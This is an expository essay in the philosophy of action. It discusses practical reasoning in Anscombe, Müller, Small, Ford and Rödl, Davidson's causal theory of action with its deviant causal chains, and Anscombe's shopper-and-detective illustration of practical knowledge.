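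### Reasoning for the sake of an end

Ruth compared trains the evening before her interview in order to get to York. Her reasoning was something she did for an end, like her walk to the station the next morning. Müller thinks the purpose of practical reasoning explains why its inferences have peculiarities of their own, and also "demands certain restrictions on its content". Anscombe had accepted one such restriction when she confined fiats to future matters that we can affect. Müller thinks the purpose also enters into the thoughts themselves.

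He argues for this by a regress. Ruth walks to the station for the sake of the interview because the interview is her objective, she thinks walking to the station is a way to get there, and she walks on those grounds. If we explained in the same way why she was thinking about trains for the sake of the interview, she would first have had to conclude that thinking about trains would help her get to York. But she would have reached that conclusion for a purpose too, which would require a third piece of reasoning, and so on without end. The purpose of practical reasoning therefore cannot always come from more reasoning.

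Yet Ruth knows the purpose of her thinking about trains, though she may not know the purpose of her pupils widening in the dark. Small says that if she had no idea why she was going over the timetable, she would be daydreaming or putting something off. Müller concludes that a practical thought includes an awareness of its own practical function.

The regress does not quite establish this. The observer may also know that she is thinking about the soil because, say, she is curious about next month's flowers, but nobody would add her curiosity to the premise that XYZ are in the soil. So a person can know the purpose of her reasoning without using it as a premise. Müller's conclusion also blurs the distinction between what a person thinks and her thinking it, which Anscombe relied on in "Practical Inference". Small admits he has no idea how to fit Müller's insight into a framework that keeps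 the distinction sharp. He takes this to count against the framework, but it could equally count against the insight.

### Ways of acting

Small also argues from the idea of a means. The first step is that a condition of getting something need not be a means to it. The example of the man who hums while posting his letter showed this for sufficient conditions, and the same is true of necessary ones. Nobody can bake a Victoria sponge without baking a cake, but the baker does not bake a cake as a means to baking the sponge.

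Anscombe saw that no rule about entailment would separate useful combinations of actions from useless ones, and she concluded that the validity of practical inference is "not of a purely formal character". Small thinks she conceded too much. In his view, the premise should be that doing one thing is a *way* of doing another, which he writes as "doing A → doing B". The arrow is a practical kind of "if… then" that already contains the idea of a means.

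The second step concerns the terms on either side of the arrow, Anscombe's *p* and *q*. These describe states of affairs, such as XYZ being in the soil. But Small says that means are things people can do, such as *putting* XYZ in the soil. He thinks the same of objectives. If a neighbour secretly manures the bed and the plants grow, the grower's wish has come true, but she has not achieved her objective, which was to make them grow. Sometimes the result hardly matters, as when someone who has practised for months to play Schubert's last sonata well does not mind that other pianists have already played it better.

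On Small's account, practical knowledge also depends on ability. Suppose a woman wants to reach an island and knows that people get there by sailing, but she cannot sail. She could use what she knows to explain how the islanders get their post, but she can't act on it. It becomes practical knowledge of a way to the island only when she can sail, or can do something else that would put her in a position to sail.

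Anscombe also says that practical reasoning must reach something the person can do straight away. But she puts this in a remark alongside the premises, roughly that since *r* is something we can do, we act. Small points out that nobody adds a similar remark in theoretical reasoning. Anyone who can think "if *p* then *q*" can already think *q*, so we do not write "*p*; if *p* then *q*; and since *q* is something I can believe, I believe it". He holds that being able to do A is likewise part of being able to think "doing A → doing B".

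Finally, the premise is about the person who thinks it. The information that Will Small can do B by doing A is of no practical use to anyone, even Will Small, until he can think "*I* can do B by doing A". Small adds that this thought is true only if he believes it. If he doesn't know that pressing a panel would open a secret door, he cannot intentionally open the door that way, though he *could* if he knew.

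The argument yields three kinds of fact that are easy to run together:

| | Getting bread | Making an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| How things are | The bakery is across the street | The butler is the murderer |
| What one can do | One can get bread by crossing the street | One can arrest the murderer by arresting the butler |
| What I can do | I can get bread by crossing the street | I can arrest the murderer by arresting the butler |

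In Jonathan Dancy's example, a detective reflects that the butler had a motive and an opportunity, gave a false alibi and had asked a chemist for rat poison, and so arrests him. Dancy thinks this is practical reasoning but not reasoning about means. Small answers that the clues support a theoretical conclusion, that the butler is guilty, which the detective then uses to decide whom to arrest. A detective who wanted to embarrass his superiors might use the same clues to decide whom to leave alone.

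Small holds that facts about bakeries and butlers support the premises of practical reasoning but are not among them. He supports this with Anscombe's own example of a geometry student who has to find the centre of a circle. The centre is the midpoint of a diameter, and the perpendicular bisector of any chord, extended to the circumference, is a diameter. Anscombe says that these two truths prove a second pair of propositions, about what we shall get if we *construct* the lines. Small replies that only the second pair explains what the student does, since someone might know the first pair and, having no idea of geometrical construction, be unable to start. He concludes that the observer and the grower have no neutral set of considerations to share.

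Small's case for building means into the premises is strong, since it deals with both the humming and the sponge. His claim about ability is harder to accept. Suppose a swimmer does not yet know that last week's fall ruined her shoulder. She wants to reach the far bank, thinks she can get there by swimming, and dives in. She has reasoned just as she would have with a good shoulder, but from a false premise. Her ability would have made the premise true, but she did not need it to think the premise. A man trying one key after another in a lock poses a similar problem, because he does not know of any key that he can open the door with it. Small says only that his point could be refined to allow for doubts about one's abilities.

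### From the general to this wire

A person with an end usually has to make it more definite before she can act. The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl puts this at the centre of his account. In *Self-Consciousness* (2007), he writes that practical reasoning starts from something general and that "its office is to arrive at a specification". There may well be several ways to specify an end, but Rödl thinks that anyone who infers from this that practical reasoning never reaches a definite action has refused to consider what practical reasoning is. This helps explain the case of the man over sixty, whose end left him free to choose between tripes and a pill, because his task was to choose a specification.

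Anscombe herself describes the process, using von Wright's hut. Someone who wants to make the hut habitable may decide to warm it, then to use a coke stove, and then to use the very stove he found in a certain shop. Anscombe distinguishes specific ends from particular ones. An end becomes more *specific* as the person settles what sort of thing to do, and it becomes *particular* when it concerns a given individual thing. Making this hut habitable, for example, is a particular end but not at all a specific one.

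Small argues that practical reasoning differs from theoretical reasoning in the directions it can take and in where it has to stop. An observer can reason from the specific to the general or back again. If she sees a man baking a Victoria sponge, she can infer that he is baking a cake, and if she knows that all cakes contain sugar, she can infer that this one does. The baker cannot reason from an intention to bake a sponge to an intention to bake a cake. His reasoning also has a point at which it must stop. A traveller can believe that his friend will come by taxi or by train without believing either in particular, and his reasoning may be complete. If he is working out how to get home himself, he still has to choose between them, since he can't take one or the other without taking the taxi or taking the train.

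Anton Ford thinks that most philosophers have left out the last stage of this descent. In *On What Is in Front of Your Nose* (2016), he observes that they treat the premise about means as a belief about what leads to what, and that Anscombe's followers and opponents differ little on this. Aristotle held that the premise concerns particular things, which we know by perception. In a passage that Small quotes, Ford imagines someone who knows that he would disarm a bomb by snipping the wire between the detonator and the explosive, but cannot tell which wire that is. He is aware that this knowledge is useless to him. A longer description of the wire might not help. He needs to be able to look at the wires and think "*this* one".

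So Small adds a second kind of practical premise. The man with the bomb needs to know that snipping the detonator wire is a way of disarming the bomb, and also that snipping *this* is a way of snipping the detonator wire. Only someone who perceives the wire and recognises it can have the second thought, and he may have to do something first to be in a position to have it. In another of Ford's examples, a person who wants to know the time has to find his watch first, which may mean turning his wrist or searching a drawer.

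Perception also has to present things in relation to the person's aims. Ford (2013), in *Praktische Wahrnehmung* ("Practical Perception"), argues that the premise must represent the things around the person as obstacles and opportunities. A rock on the path is an obstacle only because someone is trying to get past it. Small adds that whether something is an obstacle or an opportunity also depends on skill, since a ten-knot wind is an opportunity for an advanced sailor and an obstacle for a beginner.

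We can accept the point about the bomb without holding that perception must come first. Small notes that he need not pick out a taxi at the Chicago airport before he leaves London, provided he can expect that there will be taxis and that he will know one when he sees it. Anscombe's examples also pay more attention to particulars than Ford's complaint suggests. Her man over sixty uses the premise "Here's some pigs' tripes", which he knows by looking at the dish. Theoretical reasoners use such thoughts too, as when someone on a boat thinks that *that* is a whale and infers that it breathes air. But they can also reason without them, as in pure mathematics, whereas nobody can cut a wire or do anything else to the things around her without finding some of them first.

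### The parts of an action

Anscombe's man at the pump makes a single movement, which she describes in wider and wider terms, but other actions come in stages. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a cook making a salad chops hazelnuts, slices persimmons, adds watercress and tosses everything in dressing. Asked why she is chopping the nuts, she can answer "I'm making a salad", which explains the chopping as part of something larger she is doing. Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), calls such an explanation a *naive rationalisation*. He thinks it is more basic than "because I *want* to make a salad". On his account, "want" here indicates that the salad may still be at an early stage, and does not name a state of mind behind the chopping.

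Thompson holds that an intentional action consists of parts, which are themselves intentional actions done for the sake of the whole. He faults Anscombe for speaking of many descriptions of the same action when some of them fit only a part of it. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, suggests a way to defend her. When a woman gets up from her chair to turn on the light, getting up is only part of turning it on, but she is already engaged in turning it on while she gets up, so both descriptions are true of her activity at that moment.

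The relation of part to whole supports Small's doubts about conditionals. Chopping nuts does not guarantee a salad, and someone who *was making* a salad may have been interrupted and never made one. The cook needs to know that chopping the nuts contributes to the salad. This is less than knowing that "if I chop the nuts, there will be a salad", but it is also more, since many things that would accompany the making of a salad contribute nothing to it. Small also used the part-whole relation to make room for merely necessary means, as parts of a plan that is sufficient as a whole.

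Small finds a further contrast in the conclusions of the two kinds of reasoning. A man who concludes that the street is wet believes the same thing whether he inferred it from rain or from a burst pipe. But what the cook does may depend on her purpose, since she will chop the nuts coarsely for a salad and finely for a cake. In his view, the conclusion of her reasoning is chopping-in-order-to-make-a-salad, rather than chopping alone.

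Thompson holds that every intentional action has smaller intentional actions as parts, which may seem to leave practical reasoning with no place to stop. Anscombe denied that the division goes on forever. Her man at the pump flexes his muscles, but not normally as a further intentional action, and he could not say how he does it. Hornsby also thinks there must be something basic, because a person who could do each thing only by doing something else would never do anything. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, rejects both the claim that all actions divide into basic ones and the claim that none do, and leaves it to agents how their actions divide.

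Small's account does not depend on who is right. Someone who walks across a field walks the first half in order to cross the whole, but she does not have to work that out, because she knows how to walk. Reasoning can stop at an action the person knows how to do, even if that action has still smaller parts. In a minefield, however, she would have to think about every step.

Rödl goes beyond the claim that practical reasoning has its own kind of premise. Like Eric Marcus, he identifies intentional actions with certain judgements, so that the action itself is an act of thought. O'Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, objects that this view cannot account for the way actions take time. A child can be walking to school without having walked there yet, and O'Connell argues that judging is not like this. His objection is compatible with everything Small says about premises.

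### Conditions for using a premise

Anscombe thought the formal differences between practical and theoretical inference so slight that it did not matter whether we call them different kinds. One can defend her by saying that ability and perception are conditions for *using* a premise, not part of its content. Suppose a cook who has lost the use of her hands tells a pupil that one can separate an egg by passing the yolk between the halves of the shell. He does so, and he seems to be acting on exactly what she told him, even though she cannot act on it herself.

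Small would reply that the cook knows what *one* can do and the pupil knows what *he* can do. This is a real difference, but beliefs can differ in the same way. A passenger who hears that the person in seat 12A has left a bag behind will not conclude that her own bag is missing until she realises she is in 12A. We usually say that she has to recognise herself in the premise she has, not that she needs a special kind of premise. Müller himself said that a judgement counts as a practical premise "in virtue of the context", and Small agrees that a person can also reason theoretically from the thought that one thing is a means to another.

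Brown helps Anscombe here by distinguishing reasoning as an activity, which takes time and effort, from reasoning as a person's rationale, the grounds on which she thinks or acts. Looking for a watch can be part of the activity without appearing in the rationale. He also holds that reasoning well is more than following rules, because it takes a disposition to notice and remember what will help. Suppose someone innocently asks you about a friend's secret. You should not betray it and, let us assume, should not lie. You may have every principle right and still do one or the other because you do not see in time how to avoid both.

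The choice between the two views affects how much of Anscombe's parallel we can keep. Small's view implies that the observer and the grower share facts about plants but not premises, which seems too strong. An observer who sees the grower open a bag of XYZ can use the thought that digging it in is a way to make plants grow to predict a fine display. She cannot share the grower's thought "I can do it with this", but that comes only at the end of the grower's reasoning. Most of the considerations can therefore support either a belief or an action, provided we state them as ways of acting and not as bare conditionals.

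The view also affects which inferences count as valid. "I want bread; the bakery is across the street; so I'll cross the street" is not formally valid. Small thinks that replacing the middle premise with "I can get bread by crossing the street" brings us close to formal validity, which Anscombe had given up. But he builds into the arrow what she had explained by how the premises are used, so the gain comes partly from moving that explanation to a different place.

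The dispute matters more for what counts as a failure of practical reason. Suppose a man sincerely wants to be a considerate host but never notices that his guests are tired. We call such a man thoughtless, which suggests that his failure to notice is a failure of thought. Yet if his practical reasoning consists only in what follows from what, there may be nothing wrong with it, and he simply lacks information. Ford and Small can explain why his failure is one of thought, because they count perceiving what the situation calls for as part of practical thinking. Brown can reach the same verdict by treating the failure as a fault in how the man reasons, without putting perception into the premises.

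## The view that beliefs and desires cause the actions they explain

Ruth caught the 10.15 because she wanted to be at her interview and believed that the train would get her there. Philosophers who disagree about her premises can all accept that sentence, but they also disagree about how to understand "because" in it. In "The window broke because a stone hit it", "because" introduces a cause, and it is natural to think that it does the same when we explain what someone did.

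In the early 1960s many philosophers denied that beliefs and desires cause the actions they explain. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would not even have accepted that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. The American philosopher Donald Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Most philosophers of action now hold some version of his view, the causal theory of action, on which a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire cause her behaviour in the right way.

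### A favourable attitude and a belief

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints the paper first, and its opening footnote lists Anscombe's *Intention* among the books he is arguing against. But he starts from something she would accept, that a reason explains an action only if it lets us see what the person saw in it. When someone acts for a reason, he says, two things are true of her:

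- She has a favourable attitude, or *pro attitude*, towards actions of a certain kind.
- She believes that her action is of that kind.

He calls this pair her *primary reason*. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes and passing whims. Someone can have a pro attitude towards doing something without judging it worth doing. For example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and not think it worth doing even when he gives in.

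Davidson also adopts the idea that one action has many descriptions. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although these were the same action. A primary reason therefore explains an action only under a description.

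From any primary reason, he thinks, we can construct a practical syllogism. His example in a later essay is a cook who adds sage to a stew:

- It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew.
- Adding sage will improve its taste.
- So adding sage is desirable.

The first line expresses what the cook wants, and the second states what he believes. Davidson avoids writing the first as "I want to improve the taste of the stew" because that would describe the desire rather than express it. To that extent he agrees with Anscombe that the wanting which moves a person is not a premise. But he takes each premise to correspond to a state of the cook's mind, and the conclusion to be that there is something to be said for adding sage. For Anscombe, the conclusion would be the act of adding it.

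In a footnote, Davidson says that Anscombe takes the practical syllogism to correspond to a piece of practical reasoning, while he uses it only to analyse what it is to have a reason. A syllogism shows an action as falling under one reason, but someone deciding what to do may have to weigh several. By 1969 Davidson had also given up the idea that the premises deductively support the conclusion, because it made moral conflict and acting against one's own best judgement hard to understand.

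A primary reason justifies an action in a very thin sense, by showing that something counted in favor of the action from the person's own point of view. Davidson's distinctive claim is that the primary reason also causes the action.

### Two reasons and one action

Suppose a man who poisons Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire, together with the belief that poisoning Charles will satisfy it, gives the man a primary reason, and we can write an equally good syllogism for each. Yet he may have acted on only one of them. Davidson uses the case to show that people can be wrong about their own motives, but it also illustrates his main argument, that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why he did it. What do we add when we say that the man poisoned Charles *because* he wanted him out of the way?

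Davidson answers that we add a cause. His argument is an inference to the best explanation, since he claims only that nobody has offered a satisfactory alternative. The argument would be weak if reasons could not be causes at all, as his opponents believed, so he spends most of the paper responding to their arguments.

One objection to the causal view was that a want is a state, while a cause has to be an event. Davidson replies that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is also a state, and that a relevant event often accompanies the state, such as a driver's noticing that his turn is coming up. A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson had in mind, argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, while a reason is logically tied to the action. Davidson answers that logical ties hold between descriptions. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused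 B" is true as a matter of logic, but A still caused B.

Others objected that causes require laws, and there is no law that everyone with a certain reason acts on it. In Davidson's reply, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. There is no law about events reported on those pages, and probably none about hurricanes and catastrophes. Causation requires only that some law cover the two events when they are described in other terms, perhaps those of physics. The same could be true of the poisoner's desire and what he did, even if no psychologist ever finds a law about jealousy.

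Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, makes the claim more precise by comparing a desire to the solubility of a sugar cube. The cube dissolves because it is soluble, but the event that causes it to dissolve is someone dropping it into coffee. Similarly, Ruth's wish to be at the interview can explain why she set off, even though the event that caused her to set off was her looking at the clock. The causal theory therefore does not require a special inner impulse before each action.

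### Mental causes and motives

Anscombe had already accepted that there are mental causes. As Singh quotes her, a mental cause is what someone would describe if asked "what produced this action or thought or feeling on your part". In her best-known example, a child sees a bit of red stuff on the stairs, thinks his nurse calls it a bit of Satan, when she probably said "satin", and is terrified. He is afraid of the red stuff, but the nurse's remark caused his fear.

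A motive, she argued, is something else. She distinguished three kinds:

- *Backward-looking* motives, such as revenge and gratitude, give something that has already happened as the reason. Pity is similar, but its reason can be a present situation.
- *Interpretative* motives, such as friendship or love of truth, invite us to see the action in a certain light.
- *Forward-looking* motives give the end that the person is acting for, as the man at the pump does when he says that he is poisoning the household.

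Revenge is the hardest of these to distinguish from a mental cause, because the avenger answers by mentioning an earlier event, "He killed my brother", just as someone might say "The bang made me jump". Anscombe's test is whether the answer involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger has to think of the killing as bad and of his own act as doing harm in return, whereas someone who jumps at a bang does not have to think anything about it. We do say that love of truth "caused" a man to speak out, but she thinks we mean that he spoke out *in that* he loved the truth, which interprets what he did.

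Davidson can accept nearly all of this. He agrees that some mental causes are not reasons. He also agrees that a reason interprets an action by redescribing it, but notes that we often redescribe events by their causes, as when we say that an injured man was burned. Someone who boasts from vanity has a primary reason, since he wants other people's admiration and envy and believes that boasting will get them. Someone who acts from revenge has one too, because the belief in a primary reason need only be that the action is of a certain kind. The avenger wants to harm his brother's killer and believes that he is doing so, even if he does not think of it as a means to anything.

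The difference between motives and mental causes shows that being a cause is not enough to make something a reason, but it does not show that reasons are never causes.

### States of mind or facts

When it starts to rain and Jim puts on his raincoat, his reason seems to be that it is raining. On Davidson's account, however, his reason is a belief about the rain together with a desire to stay dry. Esterhazy (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, calls the view that reasons are states of mind *psychologism* and contrasts it with *normative realism*, on which they are normally facts in the world. Raz, a realist, argues that reasons are meant to guide people, and that people should be guided by what is so, not by what they believe to be so. Jim has to believe that it is raining before the rain can guide him, but he is still responding to the rain.

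The realist has difficulty explaining actions based on false beliefs. If the drops came from a neighbour's hose, rain could not have been Jim's reason for putting on his coat, because there was no rain, yet putting it on made just as much sense. In Davidson's similar example, your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe that you did it, and that belief explains my action whether or not it is true.

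Singh attributes a third view to Anscombe, on which a reason is the *content* of a state of mind. Jim's reason is that it is raining, which he can believe whether or not it is true. This fits her view that considerations, not attitudes, serve as premises. It also makes it hard to see how a reason could be a cause, since the content of Jim's belief does not act on anything.

Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, uses this distinction to propose a settlement in which anti-causalists are right about reasons and Davidson is right about explanations. When a blow breaks a glass, we can explain why it broke by saying that it was fragile, even though fragility is not an event. Similarly, on this view, the fact that Jim has his attitudes causally explains why he put on his coat, even though the contents of those attitudes, which are his reasons, cause nothing.

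Queloz backs the second half with a more general argument. When we give someone's reasons, we explain why something happened, and only a causal explanation can do that. Given a non-causal explanation, we can still ask why the event happened when and how it did, and the answer will have to mention causes. But this last point shows only that every action has some causal explanation. Presumably we can explain the movements of Jim's arms causally by mentioning his nerves and muscles. An Anscombean can grant that and still deny that we give a causal explanation when we mention the rain.

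### The climber

Davidson himself described the case that has troubled causal theorists most. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack, and the other man falls.

The climber wanted to be rid of the other man and believed that loosening his hold would do it. The want and the belief caused him to loosen his hold, but he did not loosen it intentionally or for a reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. It shows that a belief and a desire have to cause behaviour "in the right way", and the problem is to say what that way is.

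In some cases the causal chain goes astray outside the person. Davidson takes an example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the person reasoned that it would. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and send a bullet into his enemy's body, not that the noise would stampede pigs. Davidson was unsure whether this proposal would cover every such case, but it seems broadly right.

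It does not help with the climber, because his causal chain goes wrong inside him, before he has done anything. One could require that his belief and desire make him want to loosen his hold, and that this want then make him loosen it. Davidson replies that the same question now arises twice. The belief and desire might have produced the new want in some freakish way, and the new want might have unnerved him just as they did. He makes a similar objection to Alvin Goldman, who explained the simplest actions as the effects of wanting to do them. Wanting to do something can make a person do it without his doing it intentionally.

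As Singh notes, more recent causal theorists, among them Ralph Wedgwood and John Hyman, appeal to dispositions. On this view, a person who acts for a reason exercises a disposition to respond to reasons, while the climber's slack hands show only a disposition to lose his nerve. This is a plausible way to distinguish the two cases, but we still have to say which disposition is involved in acting for a reason. A disposition to do what one's beliefs and desires favour is not specific enough, because a man could be disposed to lose his nerve in ways that always brought about what he wanted. If we say instead that it is a disposition to act *for* the reasons one has, we use the idea we are trying to explain.

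Queloz reports that many philosophers have concluded that nobody can spell out the right way without presupposing the notion of acting for a reason. Davidson was one of them. He wrote in 1973 that he despaired of spelling it out, and in "Intending" (1978) he called his account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory". He admitted there that in 1963 he had expected to characterise the right way without circularity. But he did not give up the causal theory. He granted that he had no definition, but thought that many puzzles about mind and body would be solved if acting with an intention required only attitudes, actions and the relations between them, and no mysterious acts of will.

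Anscombe drew a stronger conclusion. In a passage Singh quotes, she says that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'", because whatever connection we found, we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end and in view of what he believed. This is a good objection to defining acting for a reason in causal terms. It is weaker against Davidson's later position. The climber's case shows that a causal connection is not enough for acting on a reason, but it could still be necessary.

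### Reasons as the order of an action

Anscombe thought the search for the right connection started from a mistake. In *Intention*, she argued that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention an extra feature it has at the time. If she is right, we cannot start with a mere movement and look for what to add to it. The man with the grass killer makes the point plausible, since what he did intentionally and what he did unintentionally were the same movement, with the same causes.

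Singh reconstructs Anscombe's alternative as the view that reasons are constituents of actions. Suppose I wave my hand to get your attention. For the causal theorist, my desire for your attention and my belief that waving will get it cause the movement. On Singh's reading of Anscombe, I wave for that end because, in waving, I understand myself as getting your attention. My understanding gives the action its means-end order, much as a builder's plan makes a heap of bricks the beginnings of a wall. Aristotelians call this a *formal* cause, as opposed to an *efficient* cause, which produces its effect. Since the reason is part of the action, there is no causal chain between them that could go astray.

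Douglas Lavin, in *Action as a Form of Temporal Unity* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2015), makes a similar criticism of the causal theory's method, which he calls decompositional. Philosophers who use this method split an action into a set of psychological causes and an event that could have happened without any agency, such as an arm's going up, and then have to find a relation that rejoins the two. Lavin thinks that an action is a distinctive kind of process, in which the person's reason is at work the whole time. When Ruth walks to the station, leaving the house, crossing the road and turning left are phases of one walk because she is doing each in order to get there, whereas no such purpose connects the movements of the climber's fingers as they slacken.

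The walk and the slackening do differ in this way, but a causal theorist can describe the difference too. For Davidson, attitudes can guide a movement as well as start it. When someone swims the Hellespont, he says, standing purposes give direction to the whole swim, and a continuing flow of information lets her adjust what she is doing. Lavin's criticism is a stronger objection to the attempt to analyze actions in terms of things that are not actions, and by 1973 Davidson doubted that anyone could complete such an analysis.

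The Anscombean view may also have a deviance problem. Sarah Paul, in *Deviant Formal Causation* (2011), observes that people knowingly do things they do not intend. The man at the pump knows that he is wearing out the washer as surely as he knows that he is pumping. If his knowledge gives his action its form, we need to explain why he is not wearing out the washer intentionally. Anscombe can answer that wearing it out is neither his end nor a means to it. But then his knowledge of what he is doing is not enough to explain what he does intentionally, and we still need to know what makes one thing count as done for the sake of another.

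### Whether this meets the challenge

Kietzmann thinks Anscombe's view contains a direct answer to the case of two reasons. A person acts for the reason that figures in her practical knowledge, which is her knowledge, without observation, of what she is doing and why. If the poisoner knows that he is getting Charles out of the way, that is the reason he acts for, even if he also has the other reason.

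Self-deception is the obvious difficulty for Anscombe. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial trouble, and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her. In fact he wants to appear generous, to himself and to others, and cannot admit it. Anscombe would probably have denied that this was his reason. According to Singh, she held that a man who does not know why he did something had no reason that he could later discover, even if a psychoanalyst persuades him to accept one. Few philosophers now agree with her. Davidson can explain the case more easily, because he can say that the desire to help Betty makes sense of the gift while the desire to look generous also produced it.

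Kietzmann therefore supplements Anscombe with von Wright, who held in his later work that the reason for which someone acted is the one that best helps us understand the action. To identify that reason, we ask the person and consider his character and his other actions. Wittgenstein had suggested something similar in a lecture that Queloz describes. Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with his student James Taylor, when Taylor flung out an arm and pushed him in. Perhaps Taylor unconsciously hated him, or perhaps he was pointing at something. If a church steeple was in view and Taylor was truthful and had never shown any ill will, we would accept that he was pointing.

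We do not look for causes when we decide about Taylor, and Kietzmann argues that Davidson does not look for them either. Davidson says that to interpret other people, we should find the beliefs and desires that make the most rational sense of what they say and do. Kietzmann quotes the philosopher Geert Keil's complaint that Davidson picks out the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and then simply calls it the cause.

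But how we find out a person's reason is a separate question from what makes it his reason. William Child, whom Queloz discusses, gives the example of birdsong. We can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and length, but the difference between them is that different birds produce them. Similarly, we might use a person's character and circumstances to find out which desire produced an action. Queloz replies that this shows only that the difference *could* be causal. That is fair, though Davidson claimed only that causation was the best explanation available.

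Von Wright's own account of what makes an explanation true is hard to accept. He says that when we convince someone like Adrian of his real motive, Adrian creates a new connection between his reasons and his action. But if Adrian gave the money on Tuesday, nothing he accepts on Friday can change why he gave it.

Anscombe's followers can give a better answer by appealing to the order of means and ends. A man who poisons Charles to save him pain will choose a painless poison, and will put the bottle away if the doctors find a cure. A man who wants Charles out of the way will not care about the pain, and a cure will dismay him. Their actions differ in what each man does next and in what he would count as success. These differences can exist even if a man deceives himself about his reason, so we can still say that Adrian was trying to look generous. But accepting this means giving up some of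 Anscombe's confidence that people know their own reasons.

If both ends require the same steps, and Charles dies at the first sip, the only difference is in what the poisoner would have done if things had gone otherwise. A causal theorist will say that this depends on which desire caused him to act. An Anscombean will say that acting for an end consists in being ready to do those things. There may also be no single answer. Wittgenstein, as Queloz reports, thought that two different explanations of an action could both be correct. So Davidson's challenge does not prove that reasons are causes, since his opponents can say something about the difference between having a reason and acting on it. But what they say relies on facts about what people would do, which causal theorists try to explain.

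### Causes of belief

The same challenge arises for belief. A juror has heard strong evidence that the defendant is guilty, and she also dislikes people with his accent. Did she come to believe he is guilty because of the evidence or because of his accent? Singh says that most philosophers who write about basing a belief on reasons think basing is a causal relation. Wedgwood, one of them, gives Davidson's argument about action as the main reason for this view.

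Causal accounts of basing also face deviant cases. Suppose a patient believes that everyone with a certain test result has a weak heart, and that he has that result. Before he connects these beliefs, they frighten him so much that his heart starts to pound, and he concludes from the pounding that he has a weak heart. His two beliefs support the conclusion and caused him to believe it, but he did not infer it from them. They caused his new belief in the same deviant way that the climber's attitudes caused his hands to slacken. Broome treats basing as something he cannot analyse, so his position on inference is much like Davidson's on action.

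Davidson noticed part of this parallel. He says that we have no more reason to expect people always to act on their reasons than to expect them to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. In both cases a person may fail to put two things together. Frederick Stoutland, in a passage quoted in Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world* (2011), describes Davidson as holding that our basic relations to the world are causal, both in knowing it and in acting on it. On this view, the world causes our perceptual beliefs, and our attitudes cause our movements.

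Anscombe's claim that the same considerations can serve belief and action is therefore neutral between her view and Davidson's. A causal theorist can agree that the observer and the grower rely on the same facts about XYZ, and add that the observer's beliefs cause her prediction and the grower's belief and desire cause her digging. An Anscombean can deny both causal claims. The parallel makes it awkward to say that reasons are causes in one case but not the other, since the considerations are the same and the difference would have to come from something else.

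In one respect, action is harder than belief for a causal theorist to explain. The observer believes her conclusion as soon as she draws it, but the gunman still has to hit his enemy after he has made up his mind, and Bennett's pigs can intervene between the decision and the death.

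## Correcting the list or correcting the action: direction of fit and practical knowledge

In section 32 of *Intention*, Anscombe used the example of a man who intends to buy butter but comes home with margarine to contrast two kinds of knowledge. Later philosophers turned her example into a general account of how beliefs differ from desires.

### The shopper and the detective

In Anscombe's example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the end of the morning, the two lists may be identical. Suppose that both say "butter" but there is margarine in the basket. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". The shopper's list needs no correction, because the mistake, Anscombe says, is "in the man's performance" (Schwenkler quotes the passage in full in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*).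 If the man's wife pointed out the margarine, he would hardly reply by changing the word on the list; he would have to go back to the shop.

Anscombe says it makes no difference who wrote the shopper's list. The list expresses his intention if he wrote it and is an order if his wife did, but either way a mismatch between the list and what he buys can show that he did something wrong. A mismatch does not always show this, and Schwenkler sets aside cases in which the man could not find any butter, had run out of money or decided that butter wasn't worth buying after all.

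Anscombe takes the idea of a mistake in performance from a remark she credits to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus. Her simplest example is someone who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. What he said was false, but he was not lying, and he had not misjudged any evidence about what he would do. Anscombe therefore allows that "I'm going to do this" can be false either because the speaker is lying or because he does not carry out his intention.

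Such mistakes usually involve a false belief as well. The man at Button B thinks he is pressing Button A, and the shopper probably thinks the packet contains butter. Schwenkler quotes Adrian Haddock's comment that although the mistake is in the performance, "a mistake was in the judgement" too. Anscombe's contrast depends on whether we judge the words by what happened or judge what happened by the words, so it can hold even if the shopper is also wrong about the facts.

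Anscombe tries to sharpen the contrast by asking what would contradict a person's account of what he is doing. *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands* (Hubbs, 2016) retells her story of a doctor who orders a soldier to clench his teeth. The soldier takes out his false teeth and hands them over. He cannot carry out the order because he has no teeth, but it would take another order, "Do not clench your teeth", to contradict the first. Similarly, if the man at the pump says that he is replenishing the water supply, a bystander who mentions a hole in the pipe tells him only that he is failing. A bystander who contradicts him, in Anscombe's sense, says "Oh, no, you aren't" and attacks the pipe with a pickaxe.

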